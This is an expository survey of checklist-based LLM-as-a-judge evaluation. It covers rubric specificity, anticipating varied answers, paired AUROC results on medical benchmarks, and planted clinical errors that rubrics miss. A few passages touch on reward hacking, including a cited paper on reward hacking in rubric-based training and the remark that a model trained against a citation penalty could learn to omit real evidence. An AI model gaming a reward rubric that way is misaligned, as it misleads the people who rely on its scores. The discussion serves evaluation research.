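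A correct "no" on a sound item can also conflict with a sound overall rating, because the fault may matter little to the response as a whole. An expert may give an excellent 300-word letter a 5 even though it fails an item asking for about 250 words. If the judge lowers its own rating to 3 because of that item, it has given one failure too much weight. A small judge may also answer a sound item wrongly. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, asked models the same checklist questions repeatedly, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave conflicting answers to more than half of them within three tries. Larger models were more consistent. Since the removal test used only a 7B judge, it can't distinguish bad items from good items that the judge answered wrongly.

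The other judges are also old. When Furuhashi and colleagues presented the study in November 2025, the GPT-4o they used was over a year old, and their newest judge dated from January 2025. Asgari and colleagues tested three much newer judges, from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, and their results make the first reading more plausible for generated lists in general. The judges checked reports about security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, where the researchers knew which reports were correct. Depending on the judge, they passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when using a six-item list written by hand, but 0% to 4% when using a twelve-item list written by a model.

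The generated items were specific, but they required things nobody had asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Asgari and colleagues count a report as failed if it misses a single item, so one such requirement can fail a report that meets all the others. Swapping one judge for another hardly changed the result, so a stronger judge does not make up for a list that requires the wrong content.

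A similar effect appeared with human labels on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on source documents. Without a checklist, the judge accepted 81% of the responses that people had considered faithful to the source. With ten generic items, it accepted 41%, while the share of unfaithful responses it caught rose only from 88% to 95%. One item forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, but the human annotators had accepted light inferences.

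### Correct and hallucinated medical answers

*When Rubrics Fail* avoids inconsistent human ratings by using answers already known to be right or wrong. They come from MedHallu, a dataset of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a convincing but false ("hallucinated") one. Each question is a research paper's title reworded as a question, and the correct answer is the conclusion of that paper's abstract. A model wrote the false answer to resemble the correct one. Each pair's difficulty rating depends on how many of three strong models failed to spot the hallucination.

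The researchers started with 1,000 pairs and kept 490. In the other 510, the correct answer referred to its own study, with phrases such as "our findings", while the hallucinated answer usually did not, so a judge could have told them apart without knowing any medicine.

They then scored both answers in each pair with three kinds of list. The generic list has the same 12 items for every question, such as whether the response is medically accurate. OpenRubrics, a model trained to write rubrics, produced an average of 8.4 items per question, but it is prompted to write universal principles. RubricHub, a system that combines drafts from several models, produced an average of 28.8 items and named particular facts. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, a specific item checks whether the answer identifies an autoimmune attack on the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas.

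The measure of success is paired AUROC. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and in its usual form it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The paired version compares only the two answers to the same question:

$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the number in which the correct answer scores higher, and $T$ is the number of ties. If the correct answer wins six pairs out of ten, ties three and loses one, the value is 0.75. A value of 1 means the correct answer always wins, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A win by one point counts as much as a win by twenty.

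| List | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 | 0.211 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 | 0.043 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.041 |

Results with the generic list depended heavily on the judge. Qwen3 14B with RubricHub's lists did almost as well as GPT-4.1 with the generic list. On hard pairs, Qwen3 14B scored 0.397 with the generic list, preferring the hallucinated answer more often than the correct one, and 0.736 with RubricHub's lists.

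The strongest judge, GPT-4.1, gained much less. Its score rose from 0.641 to 0.792 on hard pairs but fell from 0.863 to 0.798 on medium ones and from 0.933 to 0.907 on easy ones, although both declines are small enough to be due to chance. It could evidently handle the easier questions without help.

The lists from OpenRubrics also narrowed the gap between judges, but mostly by making GPT-4.1 worse. Although they are input-specific, their items are largely surface-level, so they gave the weaker judges few facts to use. The generic list at least included items on checking for factual errors and conformity with medical guidelines, which accounted for most of GPT-4.1's success with that list.

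### What the named facts contributed

A weak judge often fails to work out what to look for, and a specific item supplies this. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this by giving small judges GPT-4o's analysis of each response and measuring how often they agreed with a different strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which of two responses was better. Agreement rose from 36% to 58% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 62% to 63% for one with 72 billion. Wei and colleagues describe checklist questions as another way to pass on a strong model's knowledge, for example by stating the correct final answer.

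*When Rubrics Fail* tested whether GPT-4.1's results on the 195 hard pairs depended on the facts in RubricHub's lists. A model labeled 79% of the items for these pairs as fact-checking items, which someone could settle by looking something up. The researchers removed these items and recalculated the results.

| Hard pairs, GPT-4.1 | Correct answer wins | Tie | Hallucinated answer wins | Paired AUROC |
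|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 77.4% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 0.792 |
| Without fact-checking items | 46.7% | 39.0% | 14.4% | 0.662 |

Most of the lost wins became ties. The remaining items cover things like tone and structure, where a convincing false answer does as well as a true one. Without an item that mentions the disputed fact, the two answers often get the same score.

Shorter lists may explain part of the rise in ties, though. Removing 79% of the items leaves about six per question, and two answers are more likely to tie on six items than on 29. Removing the same number of items at random would have shown how much of the drop came from length.

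Comparing single items gives some further support. Among items that at least one of the two answers met, fact-checking items were about twice as likely as the others to distinguish the correct answer from the hallucinated one. However, this breakdown contains an error, because it shows no items that only the hallucinated answer met, which is hard to reconcile with that answer winning 19% of the pairs.

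When RubricHub wrote the items, it also had the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from, an advantage few checklist writers will have. The researchers tested a much simpler method, a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Given the abstract and the two answers, it did nearly as well on hard pairs as the judges with their 29 items. For this reason, the researchers call MedHallu an "unusually friendly benchmark". The experiment shows that correct facts in a list help a judge, but it doesn't show that a writer without the source would include them.

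### Why the two studies differ

The medical study changed the lists far more than Furuhashi and colleagues did. Specify added one line to a prompt, and for many tasks this barely changed the list. For example, all six methods produced similar items for a task that asked for an explanation of three types of machine learning. RubricHub's lists were more than twice as long as the generic one and contained many specific facts. Those facts came from a research abstract, while GPT-4o wrote the Specify items without such a source.

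The questions also differed in whether they had an answer that an item could state. A question about the cause of a disease has one, but most InFoBench tasks, such as writing an email, do not. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports the same divide in a study of rubrics with added subject knowledge. Agreement between judges rose by 22% in education and 27% in academic subjects, where there are shared standards, but fell in subjective fields.

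*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with human annotators. Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a judge matched human verdicts. For ratings, the judge's score had to be close to the human rating, so a list that made the judge too strict counted as a failure even if it put the responses in the right order. Paired AUROC doesn't require scores to be close to human ratings. On the hard MedHallu pairs, 73% of the fact-checking items were met by neither answer, so a correct answer could win its pair with a very low score. The same lists might have done badly if the researchers had compared their scores with a doctor's ratings.

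## The argument for anticipating the range of answers

The Specify prompt asked for items that take possible answers into account, but Furuhashi and colleagues say little about why this should help. The argument for it, put together from several papers, goes roughly like this:

1. An item separates two responses only if one meets it and the other does not.
2. A judge with a list mostly checks what is on the list.
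3. Most inputs allow several kinds of answer.
4. A writer who pictures only one kind of answer writes items that misjudge the others.
5. So the writer should first work out which answers the input is likely to get, both good and bad, and then write items that sort them.

### How well the premises hold up

That an item separates responses only when they differ on it is simple arithmetic. With a summed score, the gap between responses A and B is

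$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(z_j^A - z_j^B)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

When a score is the share of items met, adding an item that both responses meet shrinks the gap between their scores. If a list has one item and only A meets it, the gap is 1. Adding nine items that both responses meet shrinks it to 0.1. Such items can still be worth keeping. A list for a medical assistant should check for the right emergency number even if every current model gives it, because a later model may not. An item has to separate responses to help rank them, but that isn't enough, because it may favor the worse one.

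When two responses get the same result on every checklist item, the judge has to choose between them on some other basis. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1,147 response pairs with checklists by expert annotators, describes two answers about hydration that both met every item. The judge picked one as closer to "healthy hydration practices", which no item mentioned.

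There is good evidence that judges check what is listed. In the cloud-security test, Asgari and colleagues also had the judges give verdicts without a list. Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, Haiku passed 83% and Opus passed 75%. The judges had no instruction to check for completeness. With the six hand-written items, Sonnet caught every flawed report.

Human judges follow lists too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had two annotators choose the better response in 100 of their pairs. The annotators agreed with the existing human preference 92% of the time when they used lists written by experts, but only 61% of the time when they used lists written by a Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. The annotators did not judge the pairs without a list, so we can't tell from the drop how much the poor lists changed their own opinions.

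However, judges sometimes add requirements that are not on the list, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples. In one, an answer correctly described filters for finding public code on GitHub, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not calling them a necessary safeguard, although the item did not require this.

The claim that most inputs allow several kinds of answer is harder to confirm. Furuhashi and colleagues sorted inputs by hand into closed ones, where responses tend to converge, and open ones, where they tend to diverge. They sampled a tenth of each LLMBar subset and classed 75 of the 85 inputs (88%) as open. They also sorted all 50 InFoBench tasks and classed 43 (86%) as open.

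But the argument applies only to open tasks where good answers differ in kind, as when one response does a calculation and another asks for a missing number. The email requesting a day off is also an open task, but every good rewrite makes the request, gives the date and sounds professional, so the same items fit them all even though the wording will vary. The share of inputs where good answers differ in kind is probably well below 88%.

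*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists the faults that result when writers picture a single answer. An item may require one tool or method where several would do, assume a country or an audience that the user never mentioned, or penalize a reasonable caveat. If a user wants Python code that reads a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), the checklist should check that the code handles commas inside quotation marks, but not which library it uses. The guide allows such strictness when the user asked for it.

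To measure how common such items are, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 574 items written by experts and 732 written by models on how rigid each was and how necessary for the user's request. It rated 13.7% of the models' items as both rigid and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the experts'. Most generated items do not have this fault, but on a list of five, one that does is enough to move the score by 0.2.

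### Keeping room at the top

A list can also stop working because models improve. If the writer anticipates only the answers today's models give, a better model may meet every item, and the list will no longer separate its good responses from its excellent ones. *Rubricon* uses "headroom" for a list's ability to keep distinguishing between the responses of stronger future models, and advises against items that any existing model would pass. The instructions in *Chasing the Tail* give the rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the items.

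Headroom matters most when the scores serve as a training reward. In the standard setup that Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyze there, training turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into a new model $\pi_r$ that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the score, and a smaller $\beta$ lets training move the model further from where it started. If $\beta$ is 0.1, raising a score from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the relative weight of that response by $e^5$, or about 148. The trained model therefore gives mostly responses that score near the top, and mistakes in ranking those responses do far more damage than mistakes among the poor ones. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly came close to the ideal result once training had moved the model moderately far.

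A medical question illustrates the problem. A girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve, and the user asks for the likely diagnosis. Two responses named cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. A model then compared the responses and revised the list of scoring items. The new list includes items on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and on other nerves that the clot may affect, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

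The revised list separates the two responses but may not rank them correctly. The user asked only for the likely diagnosis, so a response that gives it, explains it and calls it an emergency could be complete without mentioning scans. Adding items for headroom can therefore introduce requirements the user didn't ask for, which a survey of possible answers should prevent. A writer can limit this by asking, for each new item, whether the user would be worse off without what it requires.

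### Two requests that generated lists misjudged

In RubricBench, the most instructive failures of generated lists involve requests that a model cannot fulfill as worded. One user asked for Java code to convert any SQL query into one for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and said the code should "handle all the cases". No short program can do this, because SQL has many dialects and some of its features have no direct equivalent in MongoDB.

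Response A was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. Response B said that full coverage was not feasible and proposed to support a defined part of SQL. Under the experts' list, a response should acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, say which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and implement those it supports. The generated list instead required full coverage, particular software libraries and a particular way of organizing the code. B is therefore better by the experts' list, and A by the generated one.

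The generated list was evidently written with one answer in mind, a finished program built in a familiar way. Surveying the likely answers would have turned up at least three more: code for part of SQL with its limits disclosed, code for part of SQL with its limits hidden, and an explanation with no code. It would then be obvious to check whether a response discloses its limits.

*RubricBench* describes the same request again among its examples of judges misusing the experts' lists. In that example, A does not compile, B compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be, and the paper counts the judge's preference for B as a mistake. Either the two passages describe different pairs of responses, or the paper treats the same choice as right in one place and wrong in the other.

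The other request was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. One response asked for the rate without calculating anything, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a result. The response that asked for the rate did better on the experts' list, while the one with a number did better on the generated list because that list included whether the arithmetic was valid.

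In a third example, someone requested a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The experts' list required a refusal, while the generated list required vivid detail. In all three cases, the generated list was written as if a good response would do what the user had literally asked. The most useful kinds of answer to add to a survey may therefore be those that do something else, such as asking a question, correcting a false assumption or declining.

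### Scoring the savings question

The savings question is short enough to work through in full. Suppose that 120,000 is a single deposit that earns interest once a year at rate $r$. After 30 years it grows to $120{,}000 \times (1+r)^{30}$, which is about 291,000 at 3%. Four likely responses are:

- **Asks:** it points out that the rate is missing, asks for it, and gives no amount.
- **Formula:** it points out that the rate is missing and gives the formula for the user to fill in.
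- **Open assumption:** it says that it is assuming 3% because the user gave no rate, reaches about 291,000, and asks for the real rate.
- **Silent assumption:** it multiplies 120,000 by 1.03³⁰ and reports about 291,000, without mentioning that the 3% is a guess.

A writer who pictures only a calculation might produce this naive list:

- Does the response give a final amount?
- Does it use the compound-interest formula?
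- Is the amount correct for the rate used?

A writer who has the four responses in mind could write this one instead:

- Does the response tell the user that the question gives no interest rate?
- Does it give the user a way to get the right amount, such as asking for the rate or giving a formula?
- If it gives an amount, is the amount correct for the rate used? (Not applicable if there is no amount.)

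The experts' list in RubricBench also has three items: the response should identify the missing information, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for what is missing. The total in the table excludes any item that does not apply.

| Response | Naive list | Experts' list | Anticipating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0/3 | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| Formula | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Open assumption | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
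| Silent assumption | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |

The silent assumption gets full marks under the naive list, although it is the only misleading response of the four, and the response that asks gets none. An open assumption scores the same as a silent one because no item covers the difference between them. Under the anticipating list, the silent assumption scores lower than the other three, which all score the same. An evaluator who thinks one of those three is best would need to add an item that favors it.

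The experts' list gives a lower score to the response that openly assumes a rate, because it forbids any calculation from a guessed rate. One reason to be strict is that a single figure can badly mislead a user, since the deposit would grow to about 162,000 at 1% and 913,000 at 7%. The user may also have meant something else by 120,000, such as an amount saved every year, which at 3% would come to about 5.7 million.

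Even so, the item is too strict, and it shows that experts, too, can write a list around the one good answer they have in mind. A response that states its assumed rate tells the user everything that a response asking for the rate does, including that the rate is missing, and adds a rough figure that the user can correct. A user who only wanted a general idea gets one immediately. The item "If it uses a guessed rate, does it say so?" would pass this response and fail only one that guesses without saying so. *RubricBench* does not make clear whether its 3% response said that the rate was assumed. If it didn't, the experts' list led to the right verdict, but the same item would wrongly fail a similar response that did.

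### What anticipating items look like

If an input has only a few right answers, an item can list them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues advise against the item "names any of the Nobel Prize winners in Physics in 2023", because the judge would have to know who won. Their improved version lists all three winners, Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier, and accepts any of them.

Often nobody could list every acceptable answer. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Thousands of bags might qualify, and prices change. The benchmark's principle is to "fix the standard of completion, not the solution", so its items describe conditions that any acceptable choice must meet. In another task, an agent recommends one to three studios to rent. The items require that each monthly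 cost is added up correctly and stays under the user's limit, and that each quoted rent matches the property's own listing.

Named answers would also have gone out of date. When Huang and colleagues scored the same outputs again 30 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because the web pages that supported the agents' claims had changed. With a list of approved bags, a response would still have earned points for a bag that no longer cost under $75, but the condition about price still applied.

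Other items name a likely error and require the response to avoid it, or subtract points for it. One dietitian, after reading a model's advice on losing weight, wrote that a response should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. For the savings question, a likely error is to multiply 120,000 by 30 and report 3.6 million, which treats the amount as a yearly saving and ignores interest. A rubric could subtract points if the response does this without stating those assumptions. Such an item is useful only if some response is likely to make the error, because otherwise it won't distinguish between responses.

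A conditional item applies only to responses that take a certain path. *SoK* (2026), a study of how to grade written answers in law, recommends separate paths for alternative solutions and judges a follow-on error against the candidate's earlier decision. For example, a student who wrongly concludes that a contract is valid, then correctly works out what the buyer would owe under it, loses points only for the first step. Similarly, the item about the amount in the savings question checks the arithmetic against whatever rate the response used.

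Conditional items need a third verdict besides "yes" and "no", such as the "n/a" that Furuhashi and colleagues allowed. If the verdicts are summed into a score, the evaluator has to decide how to count "n/a". The response that asks for the rate scores 2/2 if the "n/a" item is excluded and 2/3 if it counts as a failure. Excluding it is fairer to that response, but it also lets a response avoid the arithmetic test by doing no arithmetic. The list should then include another item that applies whether or not the response does arithmetic, like the one about giving the user a way to get the amount.

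### Whether writers should see responses first

The easiest way to find out what answers an input gets is to collect some, as response-aware writing does, but evaluators disagree about this practice. In RubricBench, the experts wrote their items from the request alone to prevent post hoc bias. A writer who has seen two responses and likes the one with a table may add an item about tables even though the user doesn't need one, and the list then repeats the writer's preference instead of testing it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues later spot-checked the finished lists on responses the writers had not seen.

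The contrary view is that writers cannot know their own standards until they have something to judge. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people needed criteria to grade a model's outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new type of bad output. The paper calls such changes "criteria drift". In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a tool for scoring student essays, one grader preferred criteria based on the essays themselves and said that a rubric written before reading them made it easy to be harsh on the first few.

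Shen and colleagues tested this question directly by having GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B write lists from either the prompt alone or the prompt and eight sample responses. The models then used the lists to choose the better response in each pair in two collections of response pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| List | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
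|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| With sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |

Sample responses improved the lists by 9 to 24 points in all four comparisons. But only one of the four lists written with samples did better than no list, so seeing responses mostly undid the harm done by lists written without them. The samples may also have helped in ways other than showing the range of answers. JudgeBench contains problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and seeing eight attempts at a problem can help a model find the solution. Half of the samples also came from GPT-4o, which had written all the JudgeBench responses being compared, so the writer saw work by the model it would be judging.

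*Chasing the Tail* offers some evidence that variety helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used different lists to train a small model on health questions, and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger version of the model. With lists written from the prompt alone, it won 21.7% of the time. Revising the lists after comparing four pairs of excellent responses raised this to 31.4%, and drawing the responses from a more diverse group of models raised it to 34.4%. Outside health, diversity added one point or less. GPT-4.1 wrote the lists and picked the winners, but scores on HealthBench's physician-written lists also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

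*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) best shows both effects. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt and then after seeing a response. The experts used the responses to find errors, as the dietitian did with the paleo diet. But all three groups also began to require things simply because the response already had them. After one response opened by calling a product a poor choice, an expert wrote that the verdict should come right away. The criteria that the models added were mostly of this kind, and none covered what was missing or wrong.

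Before seeing a response, the nutrition experts wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, and afterwards they wrote 0.6. They may have felt they had already covered the point, but seeing a response that answered without asking may also have made asking seem less necessary. The language models wrote no such criteria at either stage. That fits the failures in RubricBench, where the generated list for the savings question did not cover the response that asked for the rate.

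Much of the disagreement disappears if writers look at sample responses they will not have to judge. They can then learn which errors occur without tailoring an item to one of the responses being judged. Writing a first list from the input alone also preserves expectations that the writer might forget after reading a response. Szymanski and colleagues recommend much the same order, with experts setting detailed criteria first and reviewing outputs later if time allows. Some risk remains, because samples from one model may all share a feature that the writer comes to regard as necessary.

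Writers can also invent the alternatives. In *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model tests each proposed item by writing the best response it can that violates the item, then making the smallest edit needed to satisfy the item. If the edited response is no better, the item is unnecessary. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and an item requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. A response can violate the item by noting in one step that only 29 is not divisible by 3. Splitting that step in two doesn't improve the response, so the item is unnecessary.

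Starting from a response that already meets the item would not work as well. If the model deletes both steps from a two-step answer, only "C" remains, and the item looks valuable because the deletion also removed the explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore require an item to pass both tests. Their method would probably reject the experts' ban on guessed rates in the savings question. The best response that violates the ban openly assumes a rate, and deleting that rate does not clearly improve the response.

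Yang and colleagues also found that writing out responses reveals faults that are hard to see in the list itself. They had a model add one plausible but harmful item to existing lists, then asked another model which version was better. On HealthBench lists, the second model was right 40% of the time when it compared the two versions directly, which is worse than guessing, and 91% of the time when it compared responses that followed each version. Presumably the harmful items looked useful in the list, and the harm became clear only in the responses.

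### Valid answers that nobody foresaw

No survey of answers is complete, so even a careful writer can fail a good response they didn't anticipate, especially with narrow items. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), which grades software changes without running them, reports a pattern in its scores that overly specific items could explain. It could not identify which items were at fault or how much they had lowered the scores. This problem is general, because a low score alone doesn't show whether the response is bad or the item is too narrow.

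Surveying the possible answers also tempts writers to add an item for each one they think of. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia, graded with one item for the correct answer and two for style. A response that says "Canberra" but fails both style items gets 1/3, while a wrong answer that passes both gets 2/3. Giving the correct answer more weight would help, but so would leaving out the style items, which the user never requested.

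Huang and colleagues deal with unforeseen answers by testing the items before using them. At least three people agree on the items for each task, try them on good and bad results from trial runs, and revise them until valid alternatives pass and known failures lose points. This catches an item that is too narrow only if a trial run produces an answer it wrongly excludes, so the wording still matters. For example, a suitable bag that nobody thought of can pass if the item says "costs under $75", but not if it lists the acceptable bags.

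Where no such condition exists, a writer can add a general item, such as whether the response meets the user's need in some other way. The judge then has to know enough to recognize a good alternative, but specific items were meant to supply that knowledge.

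## Errors that no list foresees

Checklist writers can fail to foresee both good answers and errors, but errors are harder to foresee. An expert can usually write down most of what a good answer should contain, but there is no limit to the ways an answer can go wrong. If the maximum dose is 750 mg, every higher number is a possible mistake, and a response can also add a false claim about something the question never mentioned. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone writing a list for use in training can specify the facts, warnings and formatting that should appear, but can hardly list every way for an answer to become misleading, tangential or subtly false.

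Long answers also contain more claims than a list has items. In *When Rubrics Fail*, a model split medical answers into about 32 separate claims each, while the HealthBench lists had about 11 items per question. Even if every item checked a different claim, nearly two-thirds of the claims would go unchecked.

### Coverage and specificity

Coverage is the extent to which a list has an item for each requirement and each error that matters. A more specific item helps the judge more but covers fewer errors. For example, "The response contains no medical errors" covers every dosing error, but a response that says to repeat the dose every hour would pass "Gives a single dose of no more than 750 mg".

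If one item at most covers an error, the chance of catching it is roughly

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{an item covers it}) \times P(\text{the judge applies that item correctly})$$

Suppose a general item covers every error but the judge catches only 20% of them, while a set of specific items covers 25% of errors and the judge catches 90% of those, or 22.5% of all errors. With both kinds of item, the judge would catch about 38% of all errors, if its misses on the two kinds are unrelated.

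### Planting errors in medical answers

The second experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* measures how often the lists of three medical benchmarks miss a known error. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI's model o3 answered about 500 questions from each of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a collection of clinical cases from the internet.
2. Two models decided which of 13 types of clinical error would fit each answer, and both had to agree. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a medicine.
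3. Another model planted one error in the answer without using the list, and left the rest unchanged.
4. A program checked the size of the edit. For a dosage error, the edit could replace no more than six tokens (words or parts of words).
5. A further model checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. A failed edit got one more attempt.
6. The benchmark's usual judge marked both versions against the list, one item at a time.

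Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist then reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, nine pairs for each error type. Two reviewers judged each pair, and in 80.3% of reviews the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one answer about a child's ear infection, the edit replaced acetaminophen or ibuprofen with aspirin. Both reviewers objected, and one named Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in children.

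Reviewers disagreed more about invented evidence. One edit attached a fictional study to a correct figure about hair transplants. A doctor thought this could persuade a patient to have the surgery, while a physiotherapist thought it would change nothing.

The table shows how often each version scored higher. A paired AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Original higher | Tie | Version with error higher | Paired AUROC |
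|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. Results on HealthBench Professional were close to chance, probably because its lists have only about two items each, so a planted error rarely affects any item.

Even the 31.1% on HealthBench overstates how many errors the lists caught. The edit only made the answer worse, so when the version with the error scored higher, the judge had often changed its verdict on an unrelated item. When the same judge marked the HealthBench pairs a second time, 13% had a different outcome. If such changes favor each version equally often, they also explain about 11 points of the 31.1%, and the lists caught the error in only about 20% of pairs.

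Changing the judge helped only a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ties were still the most common outcome with each judge. Lists also caught fewer errors in better answers. When the same model planted the errors, paired AUROC was 0.664 for answers from a weak medical model and 0.608 for answers from o3. o3's answers were longer, which explained roughly 40% of the difference between models.

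These numbers don't measure how often models make such errors on their own. Natural errors may also be larger than a six-token edit or come several at a time, which would give a list more chances to catch them.

### Why wrong doses slip through

Detection depended heavily on the type of error. The next table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 types, omitting failure to ask for necessary information, which had only six pairs. To find out which lists had a relevant item, three models judged whether each question-specific item concerned the content that the edit had changed.

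| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Lists with no relevant item | Original higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 72.8% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 45% | 60.5% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 56.7% |
| Over-triage: urges emergency care without need | 72% | 47% | 46.6% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 35% | 33.6% |
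| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31.3% |
| Overgeneralization from a narrow group | 67% | 64% | 20.3% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 19.9% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19.0% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 18.8% |
| Unjustified certainty | 67% | 79% | 17.8% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 100% | 88% | 15.8% |

The original scored higher in most pairs for only the first three types. The lists caught few of the wrong doses and thresholds, though every reviewer thought these errors could change a patient's care.

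Under-triage is easy to foresee because the urgency is clear from the question. A doctor who reads about chest pain will write an item on calling for emergency help, and any answer that tells the patient to wait will fail it, however it is worded. A dose item is harder to write in advance because the doctor has to guess which drugs the answer will mention, then give the right number for each. Thresholds pose the same problem. One of the paper's examples changes a blood-pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, and only an item with the exact target would catch that.

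The paper illustrates the danger with two answers, one safe and one with a dose a hundred times too high, that receive indistinguishable scores. It doesn't name the drug, but the acetaminophen question shows how this can happen. For the 50 kg user, a hundred times the 750 mg limit is 75 grams. A checklist might include items on whether the response recommends acetaminophen, gives guidance on the dose for 50 kg, and explains when to see a doctor. Both versions would get full marks unless an item also specified the 750 mg limit.

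A list can also miss an error when it has a relevant item. About two-thirds of the lists had an item covering the omitted step, but the original answer scored higher than the altered one in only a third of those pairs. The original may already have failed that item, or the altered answer may have passed it without the step.

The researchers also calculated paired AUROC for single items by comparing how the two versions did on each. The generic items that recur across HealthBench scored 0.54. The 0.61 reported for question-specific items covers only the 8% of them that concerned the changed content. The other specific items scored 0.51, about chance, so specific items as a whole average roughly 0.52, below the generic ones. A specific item is therefore better than a generic one at catching an error only when its writer happened to name the right fact.

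For a treatment that contradicts the evidence, generic items did almost as well as relevant specific ones (0.67 against 0.68), so the judge could evidently recognize a bad treatment without a specific item. The gap was larger for doses (0.51 against 0.62) and thresholds (0.50 against 0.64). A writer with limited time could therefore use a generic item for the choice of treatment and write specific items for the numbers that would do the most harm if wrong.

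Adding items does not solve the problem. The longest HealthBench lists, with 16 or more items, produced fewer ties than the shortest. But when the scores differed, the original won 68% of the time with the longest lists and 88% with the shortest. Each extra item gives the judge another chance to change its verdict for no good reason.

### Items for known types of error

One remedy is to write an item for each type of error in advance. The researchers turned their 13 error definitions into penalties of 7 points each, such as one for citing a fictional study, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The matching penalty caught 90.6% of the planted cases of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage, and 61.8% of wrong treatment. Because the penalties are surface-level, they caught only 30.8% of wrong doses and 16.7% of wrong thresholds.

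The 90.6% is also less impressive than it looks. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge called 29 of them fabricated. In one case, its stated reason was that "2026 is in the future". It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024, so outdated knowledge was not the only cause. The judge seems to have reacted more to seeing a citation than to whether the study existed.

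The same penalty applied to only about 1% of the original answers. That low rate doesn't show that the penalty is precise, since it may only mean that o3 rarely cited particular studies. A model trained with this penalty could learn to leave out real evidence. A newer judge that knew the date and could look up the study might avoid most of these mistakes. The penalty for failing to ask for information was more obviously faulty, since it applied to about 45% of the original answers.

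### Checking claims by search

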